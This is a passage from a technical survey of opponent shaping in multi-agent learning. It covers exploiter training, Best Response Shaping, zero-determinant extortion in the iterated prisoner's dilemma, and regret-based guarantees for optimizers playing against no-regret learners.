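In a grid game where two players earn points by collecting coins of the same colour, every victim earned 0 against an adversary free to sabotage the game, regardless of how the victim had trained. Against one kind of restricted adversary, a victim trained in self-play earned only 0.16, compared with 0.98 when playing with its training partner. A victim trained against restricted adversaries earned 0.72 in the same test.

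However, the requirement would not help much in the prisoner's dilemma. Always defecting is a best response to a player that always defects, so it meets the requirement. In Chicken, always going straight also meets it, because it is a best response to a player that always swerves. An opponent can therefore be rational against some co-player even if no self-interested learner would learn to play that way against this shaper.

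Wang, Rahman and colleagues use a different criterion in *ROTATE* (2025), a method for training agents to work with unfamiliar teammates. They look for teammates with whom the agent has high regret, meaning that it earns much less than the teammate's best possible partner would. In the prisoner's dilemma, a shaper that has learned to defect against permanent defectors would have no regret, because no other partner could do better against them.

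For a shaper, regret is the loss from transfer defined earlier, except that it compares the shaper with the best possible partner instead of one trained directly on the new co-player. A regret-based search would therefore look for the learning rules to which the shaper's skill transfers worst. None of the shaping studies covered here has tried this. It would take a lot of compute, because each candidate rule would require training another shaper.

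High regret doesn't guarantee a sensible co-player either. A teammate could cooperate only after some arbitrary opening and sabotage the game otherwise. A partner that played the opening would score very well with it, so the current agent, which doesn't, would have high regret. Wang and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring teammates to be competent from every state that comes up in training, not just from the start of the game. But their games are purely cooperative, and their teammates don't learn.

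### Chicken: higher reward, less resistance

Training a shaper against exploiters does not necessarily make it hard to exploit. The two versions of DUOS that played Chicken were trained with the same method, one on Chicken and the other on the prisoner's dilemma, but one was much easier to exploit than the other.

| Measure in Chicken | Trained on Chicken | Trained on prisoner's dilemma | Difference | 95% interval |
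|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 2.105 | 1.810 | +0.295 | +0.218 to +0.371 |
| Exploitability | 0.885 | 0.020 | +0.865 | +0.849 to +0.880 |

As described earlier, the version trained on Chicken swerves against players that go straight. An exploiter can therefore earn up to 4 per round by going straight, compared with 3 if both players swerve. The exploitability of 0.885 is close to this difference of 1.

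This follows naturally from the training objective. Retraining maximises DUOS's own reward, and against an exploiter that goes straight regardless, DUOS earns 1 by swerving and 0 by crashing. More practice against such exploiters would only teach DUOS to swerve more reliably.

Whether giving way is a mistake depends on the mix of co-players. Suppose a share $s$ of co-players always go straight, while the rest go straight against players that give way and swerve against all others. A shaper that always gives way earns 1 from everyone. A shaper that goes straight whenever its co-player does, and otherwise swerves, earns 0 from the first group and 3 from the second, for an average of $3(1-s)$. The second shaper does better when fewer than two-thirds of co-players always go straight. With Lu and colleagues' payoffs, where a player loses 100 in a crash, the threshold falls to 1%.

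Reward and robustness don't always conflict. In Stag Hunt, the DUOS version trained on that game also earned more than the version trained on the prisoner's dilemma, but both had very low exploitability (0.022 and 0.035).

### Best Response Shaping

In PSRO, the exploiters stay fixed while the agent retrains, so the agent encounters a new exploiter's response to its changes only in the next round. Best Response Shaping (BRS), from Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024), lets the agent account for that response while it learns. LOLA anticipates one small learning step by its co-player, whereas BRS anticipates the best response the co-player could learn.

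Best Response Shaping (BRS) trains a second network, called the detective, to approximate the best response to any policy the agent might have. In Coin Game, the detective estimates how the agent would react to each possible move by sampling short continuations of the game in which a random player faces the agent. The detective trains against current and past versions of the agent, with noise added for variety. The agent then follows the gradient of its own reward, including the part that comes from how its policy changes the detective's choices.

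In a six-round prisoner's dilemma, where an exact tree search replaces the detective, the agent learned tit-for-tat only when it was also trained in self-play. Without self-play, it learned to defect in the first round and then copy its co-player.

The payoffs explain why. On the original scale, a best responder that knows it is facing tit-for-tat cooperates for five rounds and defects in the last, leaving tit-for-tat with −8. If the agent instead defects first and then plays tit-for-tat, the best responder still cooperates for five rounds to win back the agent's cooperation, and the agent gets −7. Opening with defection therefore gains the agent 1 point against a best responder, but two agents that both do this defect throughout and get −12 each, while two tit-for-tat players get −6 each. Training only against best responders thus teaches the shaper to rely on its co-player giving in, as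 training only against naive learners does.

The self-play update solves this much as DUOS's averaged payoffs do. Aghajohari and colleagues prove that in symmetric games, this update is equivalent to training both copies on their combined reward.

"Best Response Shaping" tests BRS agents in Coin Game against a tree-search player that approximates a best response by simulating many continuations before each move. The two always cooperated. Against POLA, the same tree-search player earned more by sometimes defecting than it would have by always cooperating. BRS agents also cooperated better with each other than POLA agents did, earning 0.33 each compared with 0.23. Full cooperation earns 0.34. POLA did better against a player that always defects, losing 0.03 while BRS lost 0.11.

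BRS is attractive for handling unseen learning rules because a best response doesn't depend on how the co-player found it. If cooperating is a best response to a policy, any learner that reaches a best response will do no better than it would by cooperating, whether it uses gradients, search or imitation. But the BRS agent no longer learns after training, and none of its test opponents learned during the test. A slow learner might defect for a long time before finding the best response, and another might never find it. BRS would then be wrong about where the co-player ends up, whereas LOLA's problem is a wrong assumption about the co-player's next step.

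### Open-ended opponent generation

In *An Open-Ended Learning Framework for Opponent Modeling*, Jing, Li and colleagues generate a growing variety of opponents without requiring each one to exploit the current agent. They aim to train the agent to recognise and respond to its opponents.

They improve a population of six policies over 25 iterations. To make the opponents stronger, they train the policies against one another and replace the weakest with a copy of the strongest. To make them more varied, they also reward each policy for behavior that is easy to tell apart from the others'. They then train the agent against 30 of the 150 resulting policies, chosen to span the range of strength.

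In a pursuit game, a foraging game and a cooking game, agents trained on these opponents generally did better against unseen ones than agents trained on hand-written or self-play opponents. The test opponents also switched to a different policy without warning every ten episodes.

But switching policies is very different from learning. In these tests, the next policy came from a fixed set regardless of what the agent had done, so the agent had to recognise each change but could not influence it.

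Jing and colleagues acknowledge that agents trained on fixed policies may struggle against opponents that keep learning, and they leave generating evolving opponents to future work. DUOS's exploiters partly address this, since each has its own rule for choosing its next policy. However, they all come from a search for ways to exploit DUOS, so they are a narrow sample of the learning rules a shaper might encounter.

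## What can be guaranteed against a whole class of learners

A proof can cover infinitely many learning rules at once if they share some property, such as never accepting a lower payoff, whereas searching for new co-players only adds examples to the training distribution. Most of the results below are for two players with few actions, and nearly all assume a very long game.

### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

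Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, gave the general formula for the extortion strategies described earlier. If $P$ is the payoff for mutual defection, an extorter can ensure that, whatever its co-player does,

$$s_X - P = \chi\,(s_Y - P),$$

where $s_X$ is its own average payoff, $s_Y$ is its co-player's, and $\chi$ is the extortion factor.

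With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a factor of 3, the extorter's average payoff exceeds 1 by three times as much as its co-player's does. If the co-player always cooperates, the extorter averages 3.73 and the co-player 1.91. One such extorter cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after only it cooperated, 7/26 after only the co-player cooperated, and 0 after mutual defection.

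Press and Dyson prove the relation with determinants, hence the name "zero-determinant". The table gives a shorter way to see it.

| Last round | Extorter's payoff minus 1 | Co-player's payoff minus 1 | First minus three times second | Extorter's cooperation, last round to next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 to 22/26 |
| Only extorter cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 to 13/26 |
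| Only co-player cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0 to 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0 |

In every row, the change in the last column is the number in the fourth column divided by 26. The extorter's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever, so these changes average zero over a long game. The fourth column must therefore also average zero, which is the relation above.

This argument holds however the co-player chooses its moves, whether it is a fast learner, a slow one, a recurrent network or a person. Press and Dyson also prove that a co-player can't break the relation by using a longer memory or changing strategy quickly.

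But the relation only fixes how the players share what they earn above 1. If the co-player always defects, both end up with 1, so to earn more, an extorter still needs its co-player to learn to cooperate.

### Learners that follow any improving path

Press and Dyson simulated a co-player that climbs the gradient of its own payoff, and in every run it ended up cooperating fully. They conjectured that a path to this outcome always exists. Chen and Zinger (2014), in *The Robustness of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, proved something stronger: every improving path leads there. They assume that

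- one player keeps a fixed zero-determinant strategy under which the two payoffs rise together (tit-for-tat qualifies, as do extortion strategies);
- the learner's policy is four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the last round;
- payoffs are averages over infinitely many rounds;
- a round in which only one player cooperates gives the pair more in total than mutual defection and less than mutual cooperation;
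- the learner's policy changes smoothly and its payoff always rises, and it neither stops while it could still improve nor slows down so much that it never arrives.

The proof works because raising any of the learner's four probabilities never lowers its payoff, so the learner can't get stuck partway. All three prisoner's dilemma scales used in the shaping papers meet the condition on payoffs. *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (2021) proves a similar result for learners that improve in separate steps and also choose an opening move.

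This is the kind of guarantee we want for a shaper, because a single fixed strategy, with no memory of earlier episodes, gets every learner in the class to behave as intended without having to recognise each learner's rule.

However, the result can fail when its assumptions don't hold. In *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games*, Mirani and McAvoy (2021) raised the payoff for mutual defection to 3 and for mutual cooperation to 4, which violates the condition on payoffs. They then tested 100 zero-determinant strategies against gradient learners. Every strategy left some learners stuck in mutual defection, about 15% on average.

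With the usual payoffs, strategies that are not zero-determinant can also fail. One of Mirani and McAvoy's examples cooperates 99.7% of the time after mutual cooperation and less than 2% of the time after anything else. A learner could earn 2.57 against it by cooperating, but about 61% of learners settled on defection and earned 1.06. A trained neural network is unlikely to play an exact zero-determinant strategy, so the guarantee doesn't apply even to a shaper that looks like an extorter.

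Chen and Zinger's theorem also doesn't specify how long the learner will take. Press and Dyson give a formula for how much a player that always defects would gain by starting to cooperate after mutual defection, per unit of extra cooperation. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the gain is $15/(1+4\chi)$, where $\chi$ is the extortion factor. This is 3 against tit-for-tat, 1.15 against an extorter with a factor of 3, and 0.37 with a factor of 10. An extorter with a higher factor therefore gives its co-player less reason to start cooperating, and a short lifetime may end before the co-player learns to do so.

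### M-FOS and the best responder

Lu and colleagues found that M-FOS can learn something close to extortion when trained against the best-responding co-player described earlier. The possible payoffs against the resulting policy lie near a straight line that favours M-FOS, as they would against an extorter.

On the original payoff scale, an extorter with factor $\chi$ earns $-(2+\chi)/(1+2\chi)$ from a fully cooperative co-player. M-FOS's average of −0.71 therefore corresponds to a factor of about 3. No extorter can earn more than −0.5, because if it earned more, its co-player would do better by always defecting.

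An extorter cannot push its co-player below −2 in the long run, but the naive learner averaged −2.14 against M-FOS, so extortion alone does not explain M-FOS's success. Extortion works on any learner that finds its best reply, while the rest of M-FOS's success depends on the learner being slow to respond.

### Co-players that refuse

A co-player can escape extortion if it can make the extorter change its strategy. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Against an extortion factor of 3, a co-player that refuses to cooperate gives up 0.91 points per round and reduces the extorter's payoff by 2.73.

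Suppose the extorter eventually gives in and both players cooperate from then on, earning 3 each. The co-player benefits from refusing to be extorted if this happens before about 55% of the game has passed. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that "unbending" strategies can foster fairness and cooperation in this way.

If an extorter never changes, a co-player can only lose by refusing. A shaper with frozen meta-parameters can still change its policy within a lifetime, so it could either hold firm or back down when a co-player refuses. Which it does depends on whether it learned to back down in training, and it gets no practice at this against naive learners because they never refuse on purpose.

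Experiments with people fit this account. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, human subjects played against computer strategies. Extortion earned more than a generous strategy when the game was long and the subjects knew they were facing a computer. One possible explanation is that they saw little point in trying to teach a program a lesson.

Another shaper can also escape extortion by rewarding and punishing the extorter in turn. LOLA did this against the version of M-FOS trained with PPO, and both ended up close to mutual cooperation. Two fixed extorters settle into mutual defection, which is one reason to expect extortion to be unstable in a population. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) finds that extortionate strategies evolve into less coercive ones.

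### Regret

A more general theory classifies learners by their regret, which is how much more they could have earned in hindsight. It applies to any game with a finite number of actions. The papers call the learner's opponent the "optimizer". The optimizer may know the learner's algorithm or only its class.

A learner's ordinary regret is how much more the best single action would have earned than the learner did, against the same moves by the optimizer. A learner is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero as the game gets longer. Swap regret compares the learner's earnings with what it would have earned by swapping each action for its own best replacement, for example by playing Middle every time it played Right. A learner is no-swap-regret if its average swap regret per round also shrinks to zero.

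The other quantity in these results is the Stackelberg value. This is the most the optimizer can earn by announcing a fixed mixture of actions, if the learner plays its best reply and breaks ties in the optimizer's favour.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) uses a small game to show why the type of regret matters. The version below simplifies one payoff to 0.1. Each cell gives the optimizer's payoff, then the learner's.

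| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. To earn anything, the optimizer must play Bottom more than half the time while the learner plays Right, but the learner would then prefer Middle.

Now suppose the learner always chooses the action with the highest total payoff so far, and the optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The learner plays Left throughout the first half, after which the totals are 50 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. When the optimizer switches to Bottom, Left loses its lead after about 50 rounds and the learner moves to Right. Middle is the best reply to Bottom, but its total doesn't catch up with Right's until the end of the game. The optimizer therefore earns 2 in each of about 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 per round over the whole game.

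The learner has no ordinary regret here, because it earned about 0 in total and no single action, played every round, would have earned more. But its swap regret is about 450, because it would have earned that much more if it had played Middle each time it played Right.

### What an optimizer can earn from each class

Deng and colleagues prove that an optimizer can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner, as the game gets longer, by playing one fixed mixed strategy that gives the learner a clear best reply. They assume that the learner has no weakly dominated actions, which are actions that some other choice always matches or beats.

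Whether the optimizer can do better depends on the learner and the game:

| Learner | Most the optimizer can earn per round in the long run |
|---|---|
| No-swap-regret | The Stackelberg value |
| No-regret, with only two actions | The Stackelberg value |
| No-regret, in a game with a constant total payoff | The Stackelberg value |
| Mean-based, with three or more actions | More than the Stackelberg value in some games |

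A mean-based learner rarely plays an action whose total payoff so far is well below another's. Many standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which gives more probability to actions that have done well.

*Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) observes that the best long-run response to a no-swap-regret learner is to play the Stackelberg strategy in every round. An optimizer therefore gains nothing in the long run by finding out which no-swap-regret algorithm the learner uses. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any algorithm without low swap regret, there is some game in which an optimizer can earn substantially more than the Stackelberg value.

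These results are compatible with those on extortion because the two define the learner's actions differently. If the actions are "cooperate" and "defect" in single rounds, defecting always gives the learner a higher payoff, so a no-regret learner will end up defecting and the optimizer gets no more than the payoff for mutual defection. A shaper's co-player instead chooses a whole policy for each episode. If each policy counts as an action and each episode as a round, committing to an extortion strategy makes cooperation the co-player's best reply. The Stackelberg value of this larger game is about −0.5 on the original scale, which is the limit that extortion approaches.

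SHAPER's score of −0.1 against Khan and colleagues' naive learners is well above the −0.5 benchmark. Those learners had a regret of at least 0.8 per round, because they earned at least that much less than they would have by always defecting. They were far from no-regret over that lifetime, so SHAPER's score is little evidence of what it could earn from a no-regret learner.

*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies how much an optimizer can win beyond the value of a zero-sum game. Part of this profit comes from the learner's delay in responding to changes in play, and that part scales with the learner's step size times the number of rounds. The small-step calculation for matching pennies also gave a profit proportional to step size. A no-regret learner has to use smaller steps in longer games to keep the optimizer's average profit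 close to zero.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that in games that are not zero-sum, knowing a learner's rule may not be enough to plan well against it. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a plan for playing a mean-based learner with a payoff per round within a certain fixed amount of the best plan's. The proof uses games whose number of actions grows with their length, so it doesn't rule out good planning in two-action games. It does suggest that in a large game, a shaper could identify its co-player perfectly and still not know how best to influence it.

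Larger groups of learners are also harder to play against because the optimizer may earn strictly less than the Stackelberg value. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example of this with two no-regret learners.

Learners can also be designed to resist manipulation. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) constructs such a learner for games where players have limited budgets. No optimizer, even one that adapts its play, can earn more against this learner than a budgeted version of the Stackelberg value, plus an error term. The learner needs no advance knowledge of the game.

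### When the optimizer doesn't know the game

To find its Stackelberg strategy, an optimizer must know how the learner will reply to different mixtures of actions, which depends on the learner's payoffs. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) studies an optimizer that knows only its own payoffs. It can find out how the learner replies by playing one mixture until the learner settles on a reply, then trying another.

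How long this takes depends on how quickly the learner forgets. Suppose a learner weights all past rounds equally and responds to a new mixture only once it makes up 90% of them. Each new trial must then last nine times as long as all earlier trials combined. If the first trial takes 10 rounds, six trials take a million rounds in total. With a learner that remembers only the last 100 rounds, six trials take about 600.

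Brown and colleagues prove that this difference can be unavoidable. The number of rounds their method needs can grow exponentially with the number of trials against a general no-regret learner, but only polynomially if the learner has low regret over every stretch of the game. They also construct games in which an optimizer can learn its Stackelberg strategy in a reasonable time against any no-swap-regret learner, but needs exponentially many rounds against a particular mean-based learner. Their positive results assume that each possible best reply is best against a reasonably large share of the optimizer's mixed strategies, since otherwise the optimizer might never come across the right reply.

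A good prediction of the learner's payoffs could make most of these trials unnecessary. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) describes a way to use such a prediction when it may be wrong. An optimizer with two actions tests mixtures of them on either side of the point where the learner should change its reply if the prediction is right. If the replies differ, the optimizer acts on the prediction. Otherwise it falls back on an ordinary no-regret algorithm, having lost only the rounds it spent testing. A meta-learned shaper could likewise test what it learned in training before relying on it.

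*Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) considers a co-player whose payoffs are drawn at random each round from an unknown distribution. If the optimizer sees only the co-player's actions, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret shrinks to zero. Such a guarantee is possible if the optimizer also learns the co-player's payoffs after each round. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) cites other work showing that approximating the Stackelberg value can be impossible when the learner is noisy or acts strategically, as another shaper would.

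### Steering when the learning rule lies in a known set

*Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma et al., 2024) is the closest formal match to meta-training on several learning rules. In it, a mediator tries to guide a group of learning agents to a desired outcome at a reasonable cost. The mediator isn't told how the agents learn, but it has a finite list of possible learning rules that includes the correct one.

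The mediator can practise as much as it likes on simulations of every rule in the list, but it gets only one run with the real agents and can't reset them. Its strategy therefore depends on what has happened so far, so it can infer the true rule during the run. It chooses the strategy with the best average result over the list. Meta-training does much the same, with the list as its training distribution.

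Huang and colleagues prove that good average performance can also limit how badly a strategy does under any one learning rule. Suppose a strategy falls short of the ideal outcome by 0.02 on average over five equally likely rules. Shortfalls can't be negative, so the shortfall under any one rule is at most 5 × 0.02 = 0.1. Their theorem is roughly that if some strategy steers well under every rule in the list, and the mediator cares enough about the outcome relative to the cost, then the strategy the mediator chooses will also steer well under every rule.

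The same argument applies to a meta-learned shaper. If it falls short of the best possible reward by $\delta$ on average, its shortfall against a co-player with probability $w$ in training is at most $\delta/w$. For an unseen learning rule, $w$ is zero, so the argument gives no bound.

Unlike a shaper, the mediator can also give the agents extra rewards. In Huang and colleagues' version of Stag Hunt, two hunters get 5 each, two gatherers get 2 each, and if only one player hunts, the hunter gets 0 and the gatherer gets 4. A bonus of slightly more than 2 for hunting makes it the better choice whatever the other player does. Once both players hunt, they have no reason to stop, so the mediator can withdraw the bonus. This should work on almost any learner that responds to its payoffs. A shaper that is only a player in the game has to hunt alone and earn 0 until its co-player joins it.

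Huang and colleagues also assume that the agents' next policies depend only on their current policies and rewards, and that the mediator can see those policies.

### Neural networks and short lifetimes

Neural-network learners break several of these assumptions. Chen and Zinger's learner improves at every moment, but PPO estimates its gradient from sampled games, so an update sometimes makes its policy worse. Optimisers such as Adam keep a running average of past gradients, so two learners with the same policy and rewards can move in different directions. That violates Huang and colleagues' assumption unless the running average counts as part of the policy, and an opponent can't normally see that average.

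Neural networks also have no general no-regret guarantee. Gradient methods have one when the payoff has no local maxima worse than the best one, but Mirani and McAvoy's learners got stuck at such maxima even though they had only four parameters. Some earned 1.06 per round when they could have earned 2.57, a regret of about 1.5 per round that would never have shrunk.

Even the results that apply to every co-player are weaker when few rounds are played. With the strategy in the first table, the two sides of the extortion equation can differ by up to $26/T$ after $T$ rounds. This bound is negligible after 1,000 rounds but is 1.3 points after 20, the episode length in Lee and colleagues' tournament. If the extorter opens each episode by cooperating and its co-player always defects, the extorter averages 0.9 over the 20 rounds and the co-player 1.4, and this shortfall recurs in every episode.

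Regret guarantees need far more time than shaping experiments allow. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) warns that an optimizer's payoff can take very long to fall to the Stackelberg value, even against a no-swap-regret learner. As a rough illustration for ordinary regret, suppose a learner chooses among the 161,051 policies that result from setting each of five probabilities in steps of 0.1. With payoffs between 0 and 5, the standard bound for multiplicative weights allows an average regret of 1.7 points per round after 50 episodes. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take about 15,000 episodes.
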